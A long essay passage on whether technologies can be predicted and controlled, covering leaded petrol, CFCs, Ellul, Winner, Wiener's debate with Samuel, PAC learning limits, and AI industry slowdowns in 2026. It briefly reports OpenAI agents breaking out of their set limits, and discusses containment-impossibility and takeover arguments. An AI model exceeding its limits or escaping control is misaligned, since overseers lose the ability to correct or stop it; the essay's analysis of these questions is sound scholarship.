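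Other forecasters have revised their dates in both directions before any outcome was known. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, moved their dates for advanced AI later during 2025 and earlier during 2026 (*A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026*, 2026). One milestone they track is the point at which an AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Kokotajlo's median date for this moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). By August, the group's dates had moved slightly earlier again (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). These revisions may be sensible responses to evidence, but they also mean that a reader's impression of the forecast depends on when she read it.

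The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, from October 2025, contrasts two predictions of when AI would match the best human forecasters. The statistician Nate Silver expected it to take 10 to 15 years, and the economist Tyler Cowen one or two. In 2026 the institute announced, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, that AI had probably matched them on the institute's own test, although the results were close and further questions could change them.

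Cowen may have been right, but the evidence is mixed. In a separate tournament, reported in Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* (2026), professional human forecasters still beat the AI systems. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026), Good Judgment also accuses the institute of leaving important qualifications out of an earlier summary of forecasts on the subject. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but anyone can check its complaint against the full report.

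A misread survey can be as misleading as a bad forecast. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* describes a question about what share of the survey's panel would, in 2030, describe AI progress as "rapid". The institute that ran the survey reported the answers as if they were the probability of rapid progress, which is a different quantity. If every panel member were 60 per cent sure that progress would be rapid, and expected the whole panel to agree once it had seen the outcome, they would expect a 60 per cent chance of everyone choosing "rapid", not a 60–40 split. The institute corrected the report after readers objected.

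The 2022 tournament also asked about much larger consequences, including the risk that AI or another threat would cause human extinction by 2100. The institute found almost no correlation between forecasters' accuracy on the short-term questions and their estimates of these risks.

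## Can a technology be changed once its harms are known?

The British scholar David Collingridge argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that a technology's harms are often hard to correct by the time they appear. If he is right, people who cannot forecast an invention's effects cannot count on easily correcting the harms later.

### Collingridge's dilemma

Collingridge began from the premise that people can avoid a technology's harmful effects only if they know about the effects and are able to change the technology. *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) explains the argument with Collingridge's own example, the car. In 1908 it was easy to change how people designed and used cars, but nobody could predict the air pollution that hundreds of millions of them would cause. Today the pollution is easy to measure, but changing the cars is difficult.

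*Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, by Genus and Stirling, quotes Collingridge as writing that by the time a technology's consequences are apparent, "control has become costly and slow". This is a weaker claim than saying control has become impossible, though he thought it often had.

Croy objects that knowledge comes in degrees. The electric car was fairly new in 1990, but people could predict its effects much better than anyone in 1908 could predict those of the petrol car. He thinks the situation with most technologies is somewhere between knowing nothing about their effects and learning about them too late. If so, there may be a period when people know enough to act and can still do so easily.

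### Why change becomes expensive

Money already spent can make a harmful technology worth keeping, even for people who reason well. Suppose a town must choose between two power stations. The dirty one would make a unit of electricity for 5 pence, of which 2 pence pays for construction and 3 pence for fuel and staff. The clean one would cost 6 pence in all. Before building, the town should choose the clean station if the dirty one's smoke does more than 1 penny of harm per unit. Once the dirty station is built, the town can't recover the construction money, and running the station costs only 3 pence per unit. Replacing it with a clean one at 6 pence then makes sense only if the smoke does more than 3 pence of harm per unit.

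A technology also becomes harder to change as other technologies come to depend on it. Croy explains that changing one developed technology then requires changing many others, and Collingridge called this entrenchment. A city that wanted fewer cars would also have to move shops and run more buses. Habit adds to the difficulty. *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism* (2018), a blog post, describes how people quickly make new tools part of daily life and soon expect better ones, while governments struggle to keep up.

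Genus and Stirling point out that Collingridge gave further reasons why technologies are hard to change, which later writers tend to ignore. Competing firms may all try to improve the same technology and stop looking for alternatives. Experts whose work depends on a technology may shield it from criticism. Large projects that take a long time to build, such as nuclear power stations and the US space shuttle, are slow to correct because each one is a huge commitment.

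Collingridge also described a trap for planners, which he called the hedging circle. Energy planners who fear a shortage assume that demand will grow, so they build extra power stations. Consumers then use more electricity because it is plentiful, which makes the forecast look correct. The planners never find out whether people could have managed with less.

The American historian Thomas Hughes called the combined effect "technological momentum". In a 1969 article he described how the German chemical company BASF built plants and trained engineers to make ammonia under high pressure. After the First World War it looked for other uses for this expertise, and turned to methanol and then to petrol made from coal. The petrol could not compete with cheap oil. By then BASF had become part of I.G. Farben, which had invested so much that it sought state support. In 1933 the Nazi government guaranteed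 a price for the petrol.

Hughes concluded that society mostly shapes a technical system while it is young, and that the system does more to shape society as it ages. But he thought an old system could still change under enough pressure. His example was the American car industry after the oil crisis of 1973, when expensive fuel, small imported cars and environmental laws all pushed manufacturers towards smaller and cleaner models.

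### Leaded petrol

The history of leaded petrol does not fit Collingridge's dilemma neatly, because the warnings came while change was still easy. According to Sutton in the magazine Chemistry World, the General Motors chemist Thomas Midgley announced in December 1921 that a trace of lead would stop engines from knocking. Needleman and Gee write in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'* that in 1922 a chemistry professor, Mansfield Clark, warned the US Public Health Service that lead dust would probably linger near the ground on busy streets. They report that when the Surgeon General asked about the danger, Midgley replied that the company had considered it seriously but admitted that it had no experimental data.

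In October 1924, five workers at a New Jersey plant that made the additive for leaded petrol died within days of one another, and 35 more had severe symptoms of lead poisoning. The Surgeon General called a conference for May 1925. Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist, predicted at the conference that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that leaded petrol would be in nearly universal use before the public and the government noticed. Alice Hamilton, the country's leading authority on lead, pointed out that nobody can control conditions across a whole country the way a factory can inside its walls.

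Frank Howard of the Ethyl Corporation, which sold the additive, called it an "apparent gift of God". The conference lasted less than seven hours. A committee then studied 252 men, mostly drivers and garage or factory workers, for seven months and found no good grounds for a ban. It warned that longer exposure might show harm and asked for publicly funded research, but the Public Health Service never did any. For the next 40 years the companies that profited from the additive paid for the research on it.

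Leaded petrol also had an alternative, petrol blended with alcohol. In October 1921 Midgley drove a car fuelled by a blend with 30 per cent alcohol to an engineers' meeting, where he praised the fuel, though he thought alcohol made from farm waste would be expensive. By 1925, when General Motors had invested in lead, he and his superior denied that any alternative existed. Tests in 1933 found that a blend with 20 per cent alcohol performed almost exactly as well as leaded petrol.

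In 1925, most cars did not yet run on leaded fuel, and people had a credible warning and a possible substitute, but no proof. A seven-month study of working men could not have measured the effect of small doses on children's intelligence, and Needleman's research on this appeared only in 1979. The officials knew what kind of harm to expect but not how much, and they allowed sales to continue until somebody could show it.

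The industry's main expert, the toxicologist Robert Kehoe, made the harm from leaded petrol harder to show. He found lead both in workers who handled the additive and in others at the same plant, and concluded that lead in the body was natural and harmless, but both groups had been breathing the fumes. Genus and Stirling report that Collingridge called the domination of a field by a few experts the "Kehoe problem". In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson, who had learned to measure tiny amounts of lead while dating the Earth, published evidence that modern people carried hundreds of times more lead than their pre-industrial ancestors.

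In 1970 most American petrol contained lead, and at the peak American cars released at least 200,000 tonnes of it a year. The move away from lead began that year, when General Motors announced that it would fit catalytic converters to meet a new clean air law. Lead ruins the platinum inside these converters. General Motors had sold its share of Ethyl, which made the lead additive, in 1962. In 1973 the Environmental Protection Agency ordered a gradual reduction in the lead content of petrol, partly to make sure that lead would not return if carmakers found a substitute for platinum.

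The additive's makers fought the order in court and lost. A newspaper advertisement claimed that removing lead would waste a million barrels of oil a day, but the agency estimated 30,000. When people say that change has become too expensive, it is therefore worth asking who did the calculation. Between 1976 and 1980 the amount of lead in American petrol halved, and the average American's blood lead fell by 37 per cent.

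The industry had attacked Needleman's research and character, so he was not a neutral historian, but he and Gee quote letters and conference records that others can check. UNEP's *Era of leaded petrol over* (2021) reports that 117 countries still used leaded petrol in 2002, and that Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in July 2021, which was 99 years after Clark's warning.

### CFCs

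Midgley also helped to develop CFCs. Chemists made the first one in 1928, according to NOAA's *Defining the Threat to the Ozone Layer*. CFCs barely react with anything in the lower atmosphere, and scientists thought them so harmless that they used them to trace how air moves between countries, as The Conversation's *What are ozone depleting substances* says. Higher up, strong ultraviolet light breaks the molecules and frees chlorine, which destroys ozone.

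The response to Molina and Rowland's 1974 warning was quick. The United States banned CFCs as aerosol propellants four years later, in 1978, whereas its first national order to take lead out of petrol came 51 years after Clark's warning. University of Leicester's *Ozone and CFC's* records that in 1985, 20 nations signed a general convention on the ozone layer and British scientists reported a severe loss of ozone over Antarctica. The discovery of this "ozone hole" is often credited with bringing about the 1987 Montreal Protocol treaty, but according to Open University's *Working with our environment*, some of the negotiators thought it had played little part.

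The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), called the Montreal Protocol a spectacular success. Global emissions of ozone-depleting chemicals had fallen by more than 95 per cent, and scientists expected the ozone layer to return to its natural level by 2050. The damage lasts for decades after production stops because the gases stay in the atmosphere for so long. Some of the replacements were also powerful greenhouse gases, and governments agreed in 2016 to reduce those too.

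### Why CFCs were easier to control

Sunstein explains this by national self-interest. The United States expected so much harm from ozone loss that cutting its own emissions would have been worthwhile even if no other country had joined. American companies were also ahead in developing substitutes. He contrasts this with the Kyoto Protocol of 1997 on greenhouse gases, which influential studies suggested would cost the United States far more than it gained. Daniel Magraw, replying to Sunstein in 2008, objected that ozone loss and climate change are very different problems and that cost-benefit analysis is not a reliable way to judge them.

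Self-interest alone does not explain why leaded petrol was harder to stop than CFCs. Much of the lead fell near the roads where the petrol was burned, so a country could protect its own children without a treaty. But it had to know about the harm first, and for 40 years the companies that sold the additive controlled the research. The scientists who discovered the danger of CFCs did not work for the manufacturers.

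CFCs were also easy to remove from many products. The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(1977)387* (1977) put the share of European consumption that went into aerosols at 70 to 80 per cent, and consumers could switch to pump sprays without replacing other equipment. Removing CFCs from refrigerators was harder, but refrigerators used a much smaller share. Governments could also begin with modest cuts and tighten them later. A case study for the REF, Britain's assessment of university research, describes how scientific reviews every four years led countries to amend the treaty.

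In both cases, change came more easily once large manufacturers had a reason to prefer the substitute. Two cases are too few to show how common this is. *Technologies in Decline* notes that researchers have mostly studied how technologies arise, and only recently how societies give them up.

### Ellul on technique

Jacques Ellul would probably not have counted either case as a victory for human control. In *The Technological Society*, first published in French in 1954, he argued that efficiency increasingly settles technical choices, a tendency he called the automatism of technical choice. Once engineers have measured which of several methods is most efficient, there is nothing left to decide. A manufacturer who prefers a slower method for moral or aesthetic reasons will lose business to one who doesn't.

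He also thought that techniques multiply without anyone planning it. Each one causes problems that people solve with further techniques, and methods from separate fields combine into new ones. On this view, the end of leaded petrol is an example of techniques multiplying. Engineers added a converter to deal with exhaust fumes, the converter required unleaded fuel, and the number of cars kept growing.

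This describes what happened fairly well, but the thesis is hard to refute if both adopting lead and abandoning it count as evidence for it. Automatism also explains the original choice poorly. Alcohol blends and leaded petrol gave nearly the same engine performance, so technical efficiency did not decide the choice between them. General Motors and its partners expected to earn more from lead.

Ellul did not think people were helpless by nature. In the foreword to the American edition, he wrote that a general war, an act of God, or enough people recognising the threat and resisting it might change the course he described, though he saw little sign of the last.

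### Winner on drift, reverse adaptation and sleepwalking

Winner took Ellul's theme seriously but looked for less mysterious causes. In one, which he called technological drift, many people introduce techniques for narrow reasons, and the results combine in ways that none of them expected. This explanation doesn't depend on a law of history. When a supertanker breaks up and covers a beach in oil, people chose to design and buy the ship, but nobody chose the decades of changes that made the accident likely.

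The Skolt people of northern Finland herded reindeer with skis and dogsleds until the 1960s. A schoolteacher then brought a snowmobile to the area for fishing trips, and herders soon adopted the machines because they made the annual roundup much faster. Herders no longer needed to stay with the animals all winter, so the tame reindeer went wild. The herds shrank, possibly because being chased by snowmobiles strained pregnant females. Snowmobiles and fuel cost cash, and many families had to sell their animals and give up herding, which quickly made a fairly equal society unequal.

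Winner distinguishes choosing a technology from adapting to its use by others. Skolt herders who bought a snowmobile in the first year were choosing, but those who bought one later, when the reindeer had gone wild and could no longer be herded on skis, were adapting. People often learn that a new technology threatens their interests only when it is too late to organise against it. Winner jokingly calls the resulting politics "barndoor closure", after the saying about shutting the barn door once the horses have gone.

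Reverse adaptation is his term for people adjusting their aims to suit the means they already have. An organisation with expensive equipment and a trained staff looks for something to do with them, influences the agencies that regulate it, and encourages the public to want what it supplies. I.G. Farben's search for uses for high-pressure chemistry fits this description. So does the US Federal Trade Commission's 1936 order telling Ethyl's competitors to stop criticising the safety of its leaded petrol.

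Winner also describes technological somnambulism, or sleepwalking. People think of technologies as tools they can pick up and put down, so they argue about whether someone uses a tool well and pay less attention to how it changes the conditions in which everyone lives. A driver can choose each morning whether to take the car, but she has little choice once the nearest shop is ten miles away.

As his word "semiautonomous" suggests, Winner does not claim that technology governs itself. In *The Whale and the Reactor*, he says he constantly asks how people can limit it. One of his suggestions was to deliberately disconnect a technology for a while to find out what people had come to depend on.

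### The social constructivist reply

The sociologists Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker studied the bicycle and argued in 1984 that technologies look inevitable only in hindsight. In the 1870s, athletic young men liked the high-wheeled model because it was fast and a little dangerous, while many women and older men considered it unsafe. Inventors who listened to different groups therefore built different bicycles.

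The air-filled tyre was introduced in 1888 to reduce vibration. Racing cyclists didn't mind vibration and many people found the tyre ugly, but opinion changed when cyclists using it began to win races. The low-wheeled bicycle with air tyres became standard because enough groups came to accept it as a solution to their own problems. Historians who describe this as steady progress towards the best design leave out the role these groups played.

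On this view, "runaway technology" is a poor description of leaded petrol. Midgley, Kehoe, Howard and the officials who relied on them made decisions, and talk of momentum makes it easier to forget who they were. *The social shaping of technology* (MacKenzie and Wajcman, 1999) adds the practical objection that people who believe technology develops by itself will discuss how to adapt to it rather than how to shape it.

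Winner replied in 1993 that this method works best for people who had a say. A researcher who lists the groups that argued about a design will find the cyclists and the manufacturers, but may miss anyone who took no part in the argument. Children who breathed lead from petrol in the 1950s, for example, had no say in the choice of fuel. His objection is compatible with Pinch and Bijker's main claim, because a few people can make a choice while everyone else experiences its results as something that simply happened.

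### Slowing AI in 2026

AI companies tried to slow down in 2026, while some of the harms were still appearing in their own tests. In February, Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would not pause unless it had a significant lead over a competitor, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

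"Pacing the Frontier", an open letter published in July, then called for a slower pace, as did a September essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He proposed that companies take in outside evaluators, that the industry coordinate its pace of progress, and that countries cooperate. The news agency ANI reported that Anthropic committed only to the outside evaluators, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry did not need to slow down, although Meta had delayed one of its own models.

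After its agents broke out of the limits set for them, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in August and delayed its largest planned training run, which it restarted on 28 August (*Path to Astra*, 2026). In late September it announced that it was pausing all other training of its most capable models, and Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that it had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

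President Donald Trump refused to impose a slowdown on AI, saying that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". On 29 September he vowed never to "stifle" AI. The same day, he and six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors, but the companies can ignore it without breaking any law.

The pauses are mildly encouraging about Collingridge's dilemma, because OpenAI learned of some dangers before releasing GPT-6.1 Astra and could decide on its own to postpone the release. But tests of this kind show what an AI system does over hours or days, and may not reveal how its use affects work or education over ten years. Stopping is also becoming more expensive, which fits Hughes's idea of momentum. Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned to invest about 725 billion dollars that year, much of it in data centres.

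Anthropic's change of policy in February is good evidence for Ellul, because a company that had thought a pause might be necessary decided not to pause if competitors were close behind. OpenAI's pauses count against the strictest version of his thesis, since a leading company declined to release what it had built. But the industry as a whole did not stop. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September.

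Winner's idea of drift fits this better, because each company can set its own pace but none can set everyone's. Amodei proposes coordination as a way to set a common pace. A constructivist would answer that the president and Congress could set one by law, and that Trump, rather than "the race", vetoed a slowdown. Constructivists would also ask who gains from each proposal, since a slower pace could benefit companies that are already ahead.

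The Associated Press reported that OpenAI would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. If OpenAI waits for them while competitors overtake it, that will be strong evidence that a company can still choose. Ellul's account will look more convincing if OpenAI resumes without them because it is falling behind.

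## Why are machines that learn harder to predict?

OpenAI found some of its models' dangers only by running the models, because nobody could predict what they would do. Norbert Wiener described this difficulty in 1960, when the best examples were programs that played checkers. Arthur Samuel, who had written the most successful of these at IBM, replied that there was nothing to fear.

### The exchange in Science

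In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) attacked the common belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it. He thought this belief led people to assume they could always step in and change what a machine was doing.

A checkers program scores each possible move by factors such as the pieces it would gain and how freely its pieces could move afterwards. It multiplies each factor by a weight, adds the results and plays the move with the highest total. If the weights never change, an opponent soon learns its habits. A learning program periodically reviews past games and looks for the weights that best fit the wins rather than the losses. After 10 to 20 hours of this, according to Wiener, it could clearly beat the person who wrote it.

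The programmer had chosen the factors but not the final weights, so she might be unable to explain a particular move. She could still predict some behavior from the design. For example, the programs were clumsy at finishing off a beaten opponent because they used the same weights on a nearly empty board as on a full one.

Wiener was more worried about time. He thought people could perhaps understand any machine eventually, but not necessarily before it had finished its task. He compared the operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles work but who cannot stand because he gets no information about the position of his legs. Similarly, an operator may have a working off switch but not know when to use it. One of Wiener's examples was a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, which could bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learned that he should have stopped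 production six months earlier. Even a slow factory could do this if it filled the warehouse before the sales figures arrived.

Norbert Wiener's worst case was a learning machine that decides when to launch nuclear weapons. Nobody could train it on real nuclear wars, so it would have to learn from war games. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might destroy the country while winning by those rules. Wiener wrote that people who use a machine they cannot interrupt had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

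Samuel replied in *Science* that September, and Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reprints part of his reply. He wrote that a machine is not a genie and has no will, and that "nothing comes out which has not been put in", apart from rare malfunctions. He argued that any intentions a machine seems to have are either the programmer's own or "subsidiary intentions" that follow from them by rules the programmer specified.

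### Who was right?

Samuel's reply doesn't refute Wiener's main point. It explains where a program's behaviour comes from, but Wiener was asking whether anyone can know that behaviour in time. The weights that a program finds after fifteen hours of play follow from the programmer's rules, just as the thousandth decimal of pi follows from the definition of a circle, but somebody still has to calculate them. Samuel could be the source of everything his program did and still lose to it without seeing how.

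The reply works better against the part of the article where Wiener compared intelligent machines to a clever Greek slave who dominates his Roman owner, and thought that the takeover Samuel Butler had imagined was coming nearer. A checkers program has no goals outside the game. But the bottle factory example doesn't depend on the machine having a will, since the factory does exactly what its owner asked. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist* shows that Wiener had already made this point in 1949, in an article he drafted for the New York Times.

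Samuel maintained his position. The first sentence of *Artificial Intelligence* (Samuel, 1962) describes the field as "neither a myth nor a threat to man". In *The Future of Automatic Machinery* (1981), he accused Wiener of an "almost paranoid obsession" with automation and called his fears largely unjustified. Freethink also concludes that Wiener's prophecies did not come true.

That judgement was reasonable in 1981, when computers mostly stored and processed information. But it is weak evidence about Wiener's worst fear, since no government has announced that it has let a learning machine decide when to launch nuclear weapons. Both men also found the technology itself hard to predict. Samuel noted that in 1952 Wiener had expected computers to remain severely limited, and that nobody could have foreseen the advances that followed.

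The fall in American share prices on 6 May 2010, fifty years after Wiener's article appeared, supports the warning about speed. Prices fell by about 5 per cent within minutes and then recovered almost as quickly, but regulators took nearly five months to publish their explanation. They traced the fall largely to one big sale by a program that followed a fixed rule, so even a machine that doesn't learn can be too fast for people. An automatic five-second pause in futures trading helped to stop the fall. Wiener says little in his article about this remedy, in which one machine stops another without waiting for a person to understand the problem.

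### Why robots have to learn

According to *Intelligent machines and warfare*, Wiener based his objection to learning weapons on what such machines can and cannot learn from their training. The paper applies the same reasoning to more recent methods. Between 2006 and 2009, the Italian philosopher of science Guglielmo Tamburrini and his colleagues extended this reasoning into a general account of learning robots.

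Factories have traditionally protected workers by keeping robots away from them, but a robot that hands somebody a cup cannot keep its distance. Even when a robot can avoid people, the rule is fairly easy to state but hard to carry out, as Santoro, Marino and Tamburrini (2008) point out in *Learning robots interacting with humans*. The robot has to keep replanning its movements as things around it change, and the available methods become much less reliable in a cluttered room.

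Programmers cannot list every kitchen in which a household robot will work. Marino and Tamburrini therefore expected that robots in homes and offices would have to learn general rules from experience. A robot with a fixed program would be easier to predict, but it might well fail in an unfamiliar kitchen, so designers give up some predictability to get a robot that works in more places.

Tamburrini thinks the resulting limits on knowledge matter to ethics because they affect who can answer for a robot's actions. To decide who that is, it helps to know how much a maker can promise about a robot that has learned its rules from examples.

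### What a learning guarantee covers

The best-known guarantee of this kind comes from "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning, a theory the computer scientist Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. Suppose a household robot must decide whether to pick up each object it finds. Its designers give it a finite set of *H* candidate rules, one of which is always correct. They show it *m* randomly chosen examples with the right answers, and it adopts any rule that fits them all.

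The danger is that a bad rule fits the examples by luck. Call a rule bad if it gives the wrong answer in more than a fraction *ε* of cases. The chance that a particular bad rule fits one random example is less than 1 − *ε*, so the chance that it fits all *m* is less than (1 − *ε*)^*m*, which is at most e^(−*εm*). There are fewer than *H* bad rules, so the chance that any of them fits everything is less than *H*e^(−*εm*). To keep this chance to *δ* or below, the designers need

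*m* ≥ (1/*ε*)(ln *H* + ln(1/*δ*))

Twenty yes-or-no settings give *H* = 2²⁰, or about a million rules. If the designers accept errors in 1 per cent of cases (*ε* = 0.01) and a one-in-a-thousand chance that the robot learns a less accurate rule from its training examples (*δ* = 0.001), then 2,078 examples are enough. Doubling the number of rules would add only about 70 examples.

But a robot that makes 10,000 choices a day may still average 100 errors a day. Reducing that to an average of one error a year would require about 76 million examples, by the same formula. Collecting them would take 24 years at one example every ten seconds, day and night.

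The designers also don't know which choices will be wrong or how much harm those errors will do. The formula counts a sock left on the floor and a hearing aid dropped into the bin as one error each. Marino and Tamburrini stress that under PAC learning, rare errors can still be disastrous, so a buyer who knows that a robot is right 99 per cent of the time still cannot judge the risk.

The guarantee also lapses if conditions change. Suppose the robot's rule fails whenever a glass door is in view and works perfectly otherwise. If glass doors appear in 1 per cent of the training scenes, the rule meets the standard. If the owner then takes the robot to an office where 30 per cent of scenes contain a glass door, the same rule produces 3,000 errors a day.

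Modern robots often use neural networks, for which this formula is nearly useless. A small network with a million adjustable numbers, each stored in 32 bits, has up to 2³²⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible settings, so the formula would require about 2.2 billion examples. Networks of that size often perform well after far fewer, so the formula can greatly overestimate how many are needed. But without a guarantee, the maker can promise less about how the network will perform.

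### Assumptions that nobody can prove

The calculation assumes that the correct rule is among the candidates. Marino and Tamburrini ask how anyone could check this when a machine is learning to recognise tigers from photographs. Nobody can write down the correct rule for recognising a tiger, which is why people show the machine pictures instead. The theory in its basic form also assumes that every training picture has the right label, but anyone labelling thousands of pictures will probably get a few wrong.

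They add that some simple kinds of rule are provably impossible to learn in the PAC sense. Their example is a rule of the form "(*A* and *B*) or (*C* and *D*)", such as an instruction to stop if a child is near and the arm is moving, or if the door is open and the light is off. But the 1988 proof they cite applies when the learner must state its answer in that same form, and it relies on a widely held but unproven assumption about which problems computers can solve quickly. The same rule can be written as "(*A* or *C*) and (*A* or *D*) and (*B* or *C*) and (*B* or *D*)", and efficient methods exist for learning rules in that form, so the designer's choice of form can decide whether learning succeeds.

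Another problem is overfitting, in which a rule fits the training examples but does worse on new cases than another available rule would. If every tiger in the training pictures is standing on grass, a rule based on orange against green may classify all those pictures correctly but miss a tiger in the snow. Marino and Tamburrini cite an experiment that tested decision trees, which classify things by a series of simple questions, on five tasks. With noisy data, overfitting made the trees 10 to 25 per cent less accurate on most of the tasks.

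Makers usually test the machine on examples it has not seen. Because they only count errors, they need not assume that the correct rule is among the candidates. If a robot passes 3,000 independent tests without a mistake, its makers can be 95 per cent confident that it errs in fewer than about one case in a thousand, but a robot that makes 10,000 choices a day could still make about ten errors a day. If the test pictures come from the same photographer as the training pictures, both sets may show tigers only on grass. And if a robot keeps learning after it is sold, tests done in March may be a poor guide to its behaviour in July.

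Makers therefore have to assume that their examples represent the conditions in which people will use the robot. Marino and Tamburrini compare this to the problem of induction, the philosophical question of what justifies expecting the future to resemble the past. They think this assumption is as hard to justify as the conclusions scientists draw from observations.

That comparison may be too broad, because bridges and medicines also depend on the future resembling the past, and people use both. A bridge engineer usually has a theory of which conditions matter, such as wind and weight, and can check them, although the theory may be incomplete, as it was at Tacoma Narrows. The designer of a learning robot may not know which conditions to check, because the robot's rule can depend on a shadow or a background colour that nobody thought to vary.

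### What undecidability does and does not show

Some writers make the stronger claim that mathematics rules out checking what intelligent machines will do. They rely on a theorem that the American mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. Rice proved that no method can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether what the program computes has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do.

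*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca et al., 2021) uses related reasoning to show that no program can always tell whether another program will harm people. Suppose such a checker existed. Someone could take any harmless program and write a new one that runs it first and, if it ever finishes, does something harmful. The new program would cause harm only if the original finished, so the checker could be used to find out whether any program ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this in every case, so the checker cannot exist.

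But this doesn't show that any particular robot is impossible to check. An engineer can use a checker that sometimes returns "don't know", and refuse to build anything it doesn't approve. She may have to reject some safe designs, but she doesn't need an answer for every program anybody could write. She can also ask a more limited question, such as whether the arm could leave its safe zone in the next ten seconds. For a digital model of the arm with finite memory, a computer could in principle answer that by checking every case, though it might take far too long.

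The theorem also applies to programs that learn nothing, such as payroll software, so it cannot explain why learning machines are harder to predict. The better explanation is that nobody wrote the learned rule or can easily read it, and that evidence from one set of conditions may not apply in another.

In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2020) argues that people cannot fully control advanced AI. He accepts that engineers can verify a fixed program for playing tic-tac-toe from its source code, and that it is "in every sense fully controllable". His argument concerns the case he considers worst, a superintelligent system that keeps improving itself, which he chose because a solution for the hardest case would help with easier ones. But a proof that the hardest case has no solution would not show that the easier ones have none.

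Yampolskiy quotes a strong objection from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk. Yudkowsky argues that calling safe AI impossible is a claim about every possible design, so a single working design would refute it. Yampolskiy replies in part that there is no such thing as partial safety when human survival is at stake. By that standard, almost nothing is under control, including the nuclear reactors whose risk of meltdown Alvin Weinberg calculated. A reader can share Yampolskiy's worry about superintelligence without accepting that a small remaining risk is the same as having no control.

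### Predicting the outcome without the moves

As with Wiener's checkers programs, anyone can predict that a strong chess program will beat a beginner, but not which moves it will play. Knowing the program's aim and skill is enough to predict the result, because it searches for moves that lead to a win, and any of several moves may do. In March 2016, the program AlphaGo played a move against the Go champion Lee Sedol that professional commentators at first thought was a mistake. AlphaGo won that game and the match 4–1.

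This kind of prediction can fail because the program's skill may have gaps. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program to find weaknesses in KataGo, which plays Go better than any human. Their program won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. It won by leading KataGo into serious blunders, not by playing Go especially well, and a human expert could learn the method and use it without a computer's help. KataGo's record against ordinary opponents had not revealed this weakness.

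People can also predict a machine's results only as far as its aim describes them. If a household robot is good at clearing tables, its owner can expect a clear table, but not necessarily an unbroken vase. Wiener warned of undesired consequences "outside the frame of the strategy of the game". A chess program has little scope to cause any, because the rules allow it only to move pieces, but no equivalent rules limit what a robot can do in a kitchen.

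### Checking learned controllers

For some robots, engineers can now prove what the outcome will be without predicting each movement. They usually do this by finding a quantity, called a Lyapunov function, that falls at every moment until the robot reaches the desired state. A ball rolling in a bowl loses energy to friction in a similar way, so we can tell that it will end up at the bottom without calculating its path.

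In *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers*, Li and colleagues (2025) trained neural networks to control simulated machines and, at the same time, to supply a function for proving that the machines would remain stable. They then checked the results by computer. The range of starting conditions for which they could prove stability was between 5 and 150,000 times as large, by volume, as with other methods. This is progress, and evidence that people can verify some of what a machine has learned. But the proof applies to the equations that describe the machine, so it may not apply to a real robot if, for example, the floor is more slippery than the equations assume.

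Many recent robots use large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Nobody has equations for "put the mug on the shelf" that cover every kitchen, so researchers have to test these robots. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows the glass-door problem in models that succeeded in about 95 per cent of a standard set of simulated tasks. When the researchers changed the conditions slightly, by moving the camera or starting the robot in a different position, success could fall below 30 per cent.

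Rewording the instructions made little difference to the robots' success. Further tests showed that the models tended to ignore the instructions altogether. They had apparently learned what to do from how each scene looked, and the standard tests had not revealed this.

Engineers can also run a simpler controller alongside the learned one and have the simpler one take over when the robot gets too close to a limit. Like a thermostat, it needs no forecast to do this. It is good at stopping an arm from moving too fast, but it can enforce only the limits that someone thought to set.

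### Robots that evolve

The French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy has observed that some designers want machines to surprise them. Robot evolution, for example, is meant to find designs that no engineer thought of. *Robot Evolution* (Eiben, Ellers and colleagues, 2021) calls this "second order engineering", since people build a system that in turn designs the robots.

Each robot has a digital specification that serves as its DNA. The system tests the robots and picks the better performers as parents. It then creates new specifications by mixing two of the parents' or randomly altering one. A workshop builds the offspring, and the process repeats. In 2021 no printer could produce a complete robot with its own processor, battery, sensors and motors, so the workshops combined printed parts with ready-made ones. Most research on robot evolution still took place in simulation.

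Random changes make the offspring of evolving robots hard to predict, and an old feature can evolve an entirely new use. Eiben and colleagues identify three risks. Robots might multiply until they used up local space, energy or materials. They might evolve harmful ways of doing their task, such as cutting up car tyres to get rubber. Or they might become so capable that they arranged people's lives, however kindly, much as the computers do in Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict". The group considers the first two risks more plausible than many people find a superintelligent takeover, because neither would require human-level intelligence.

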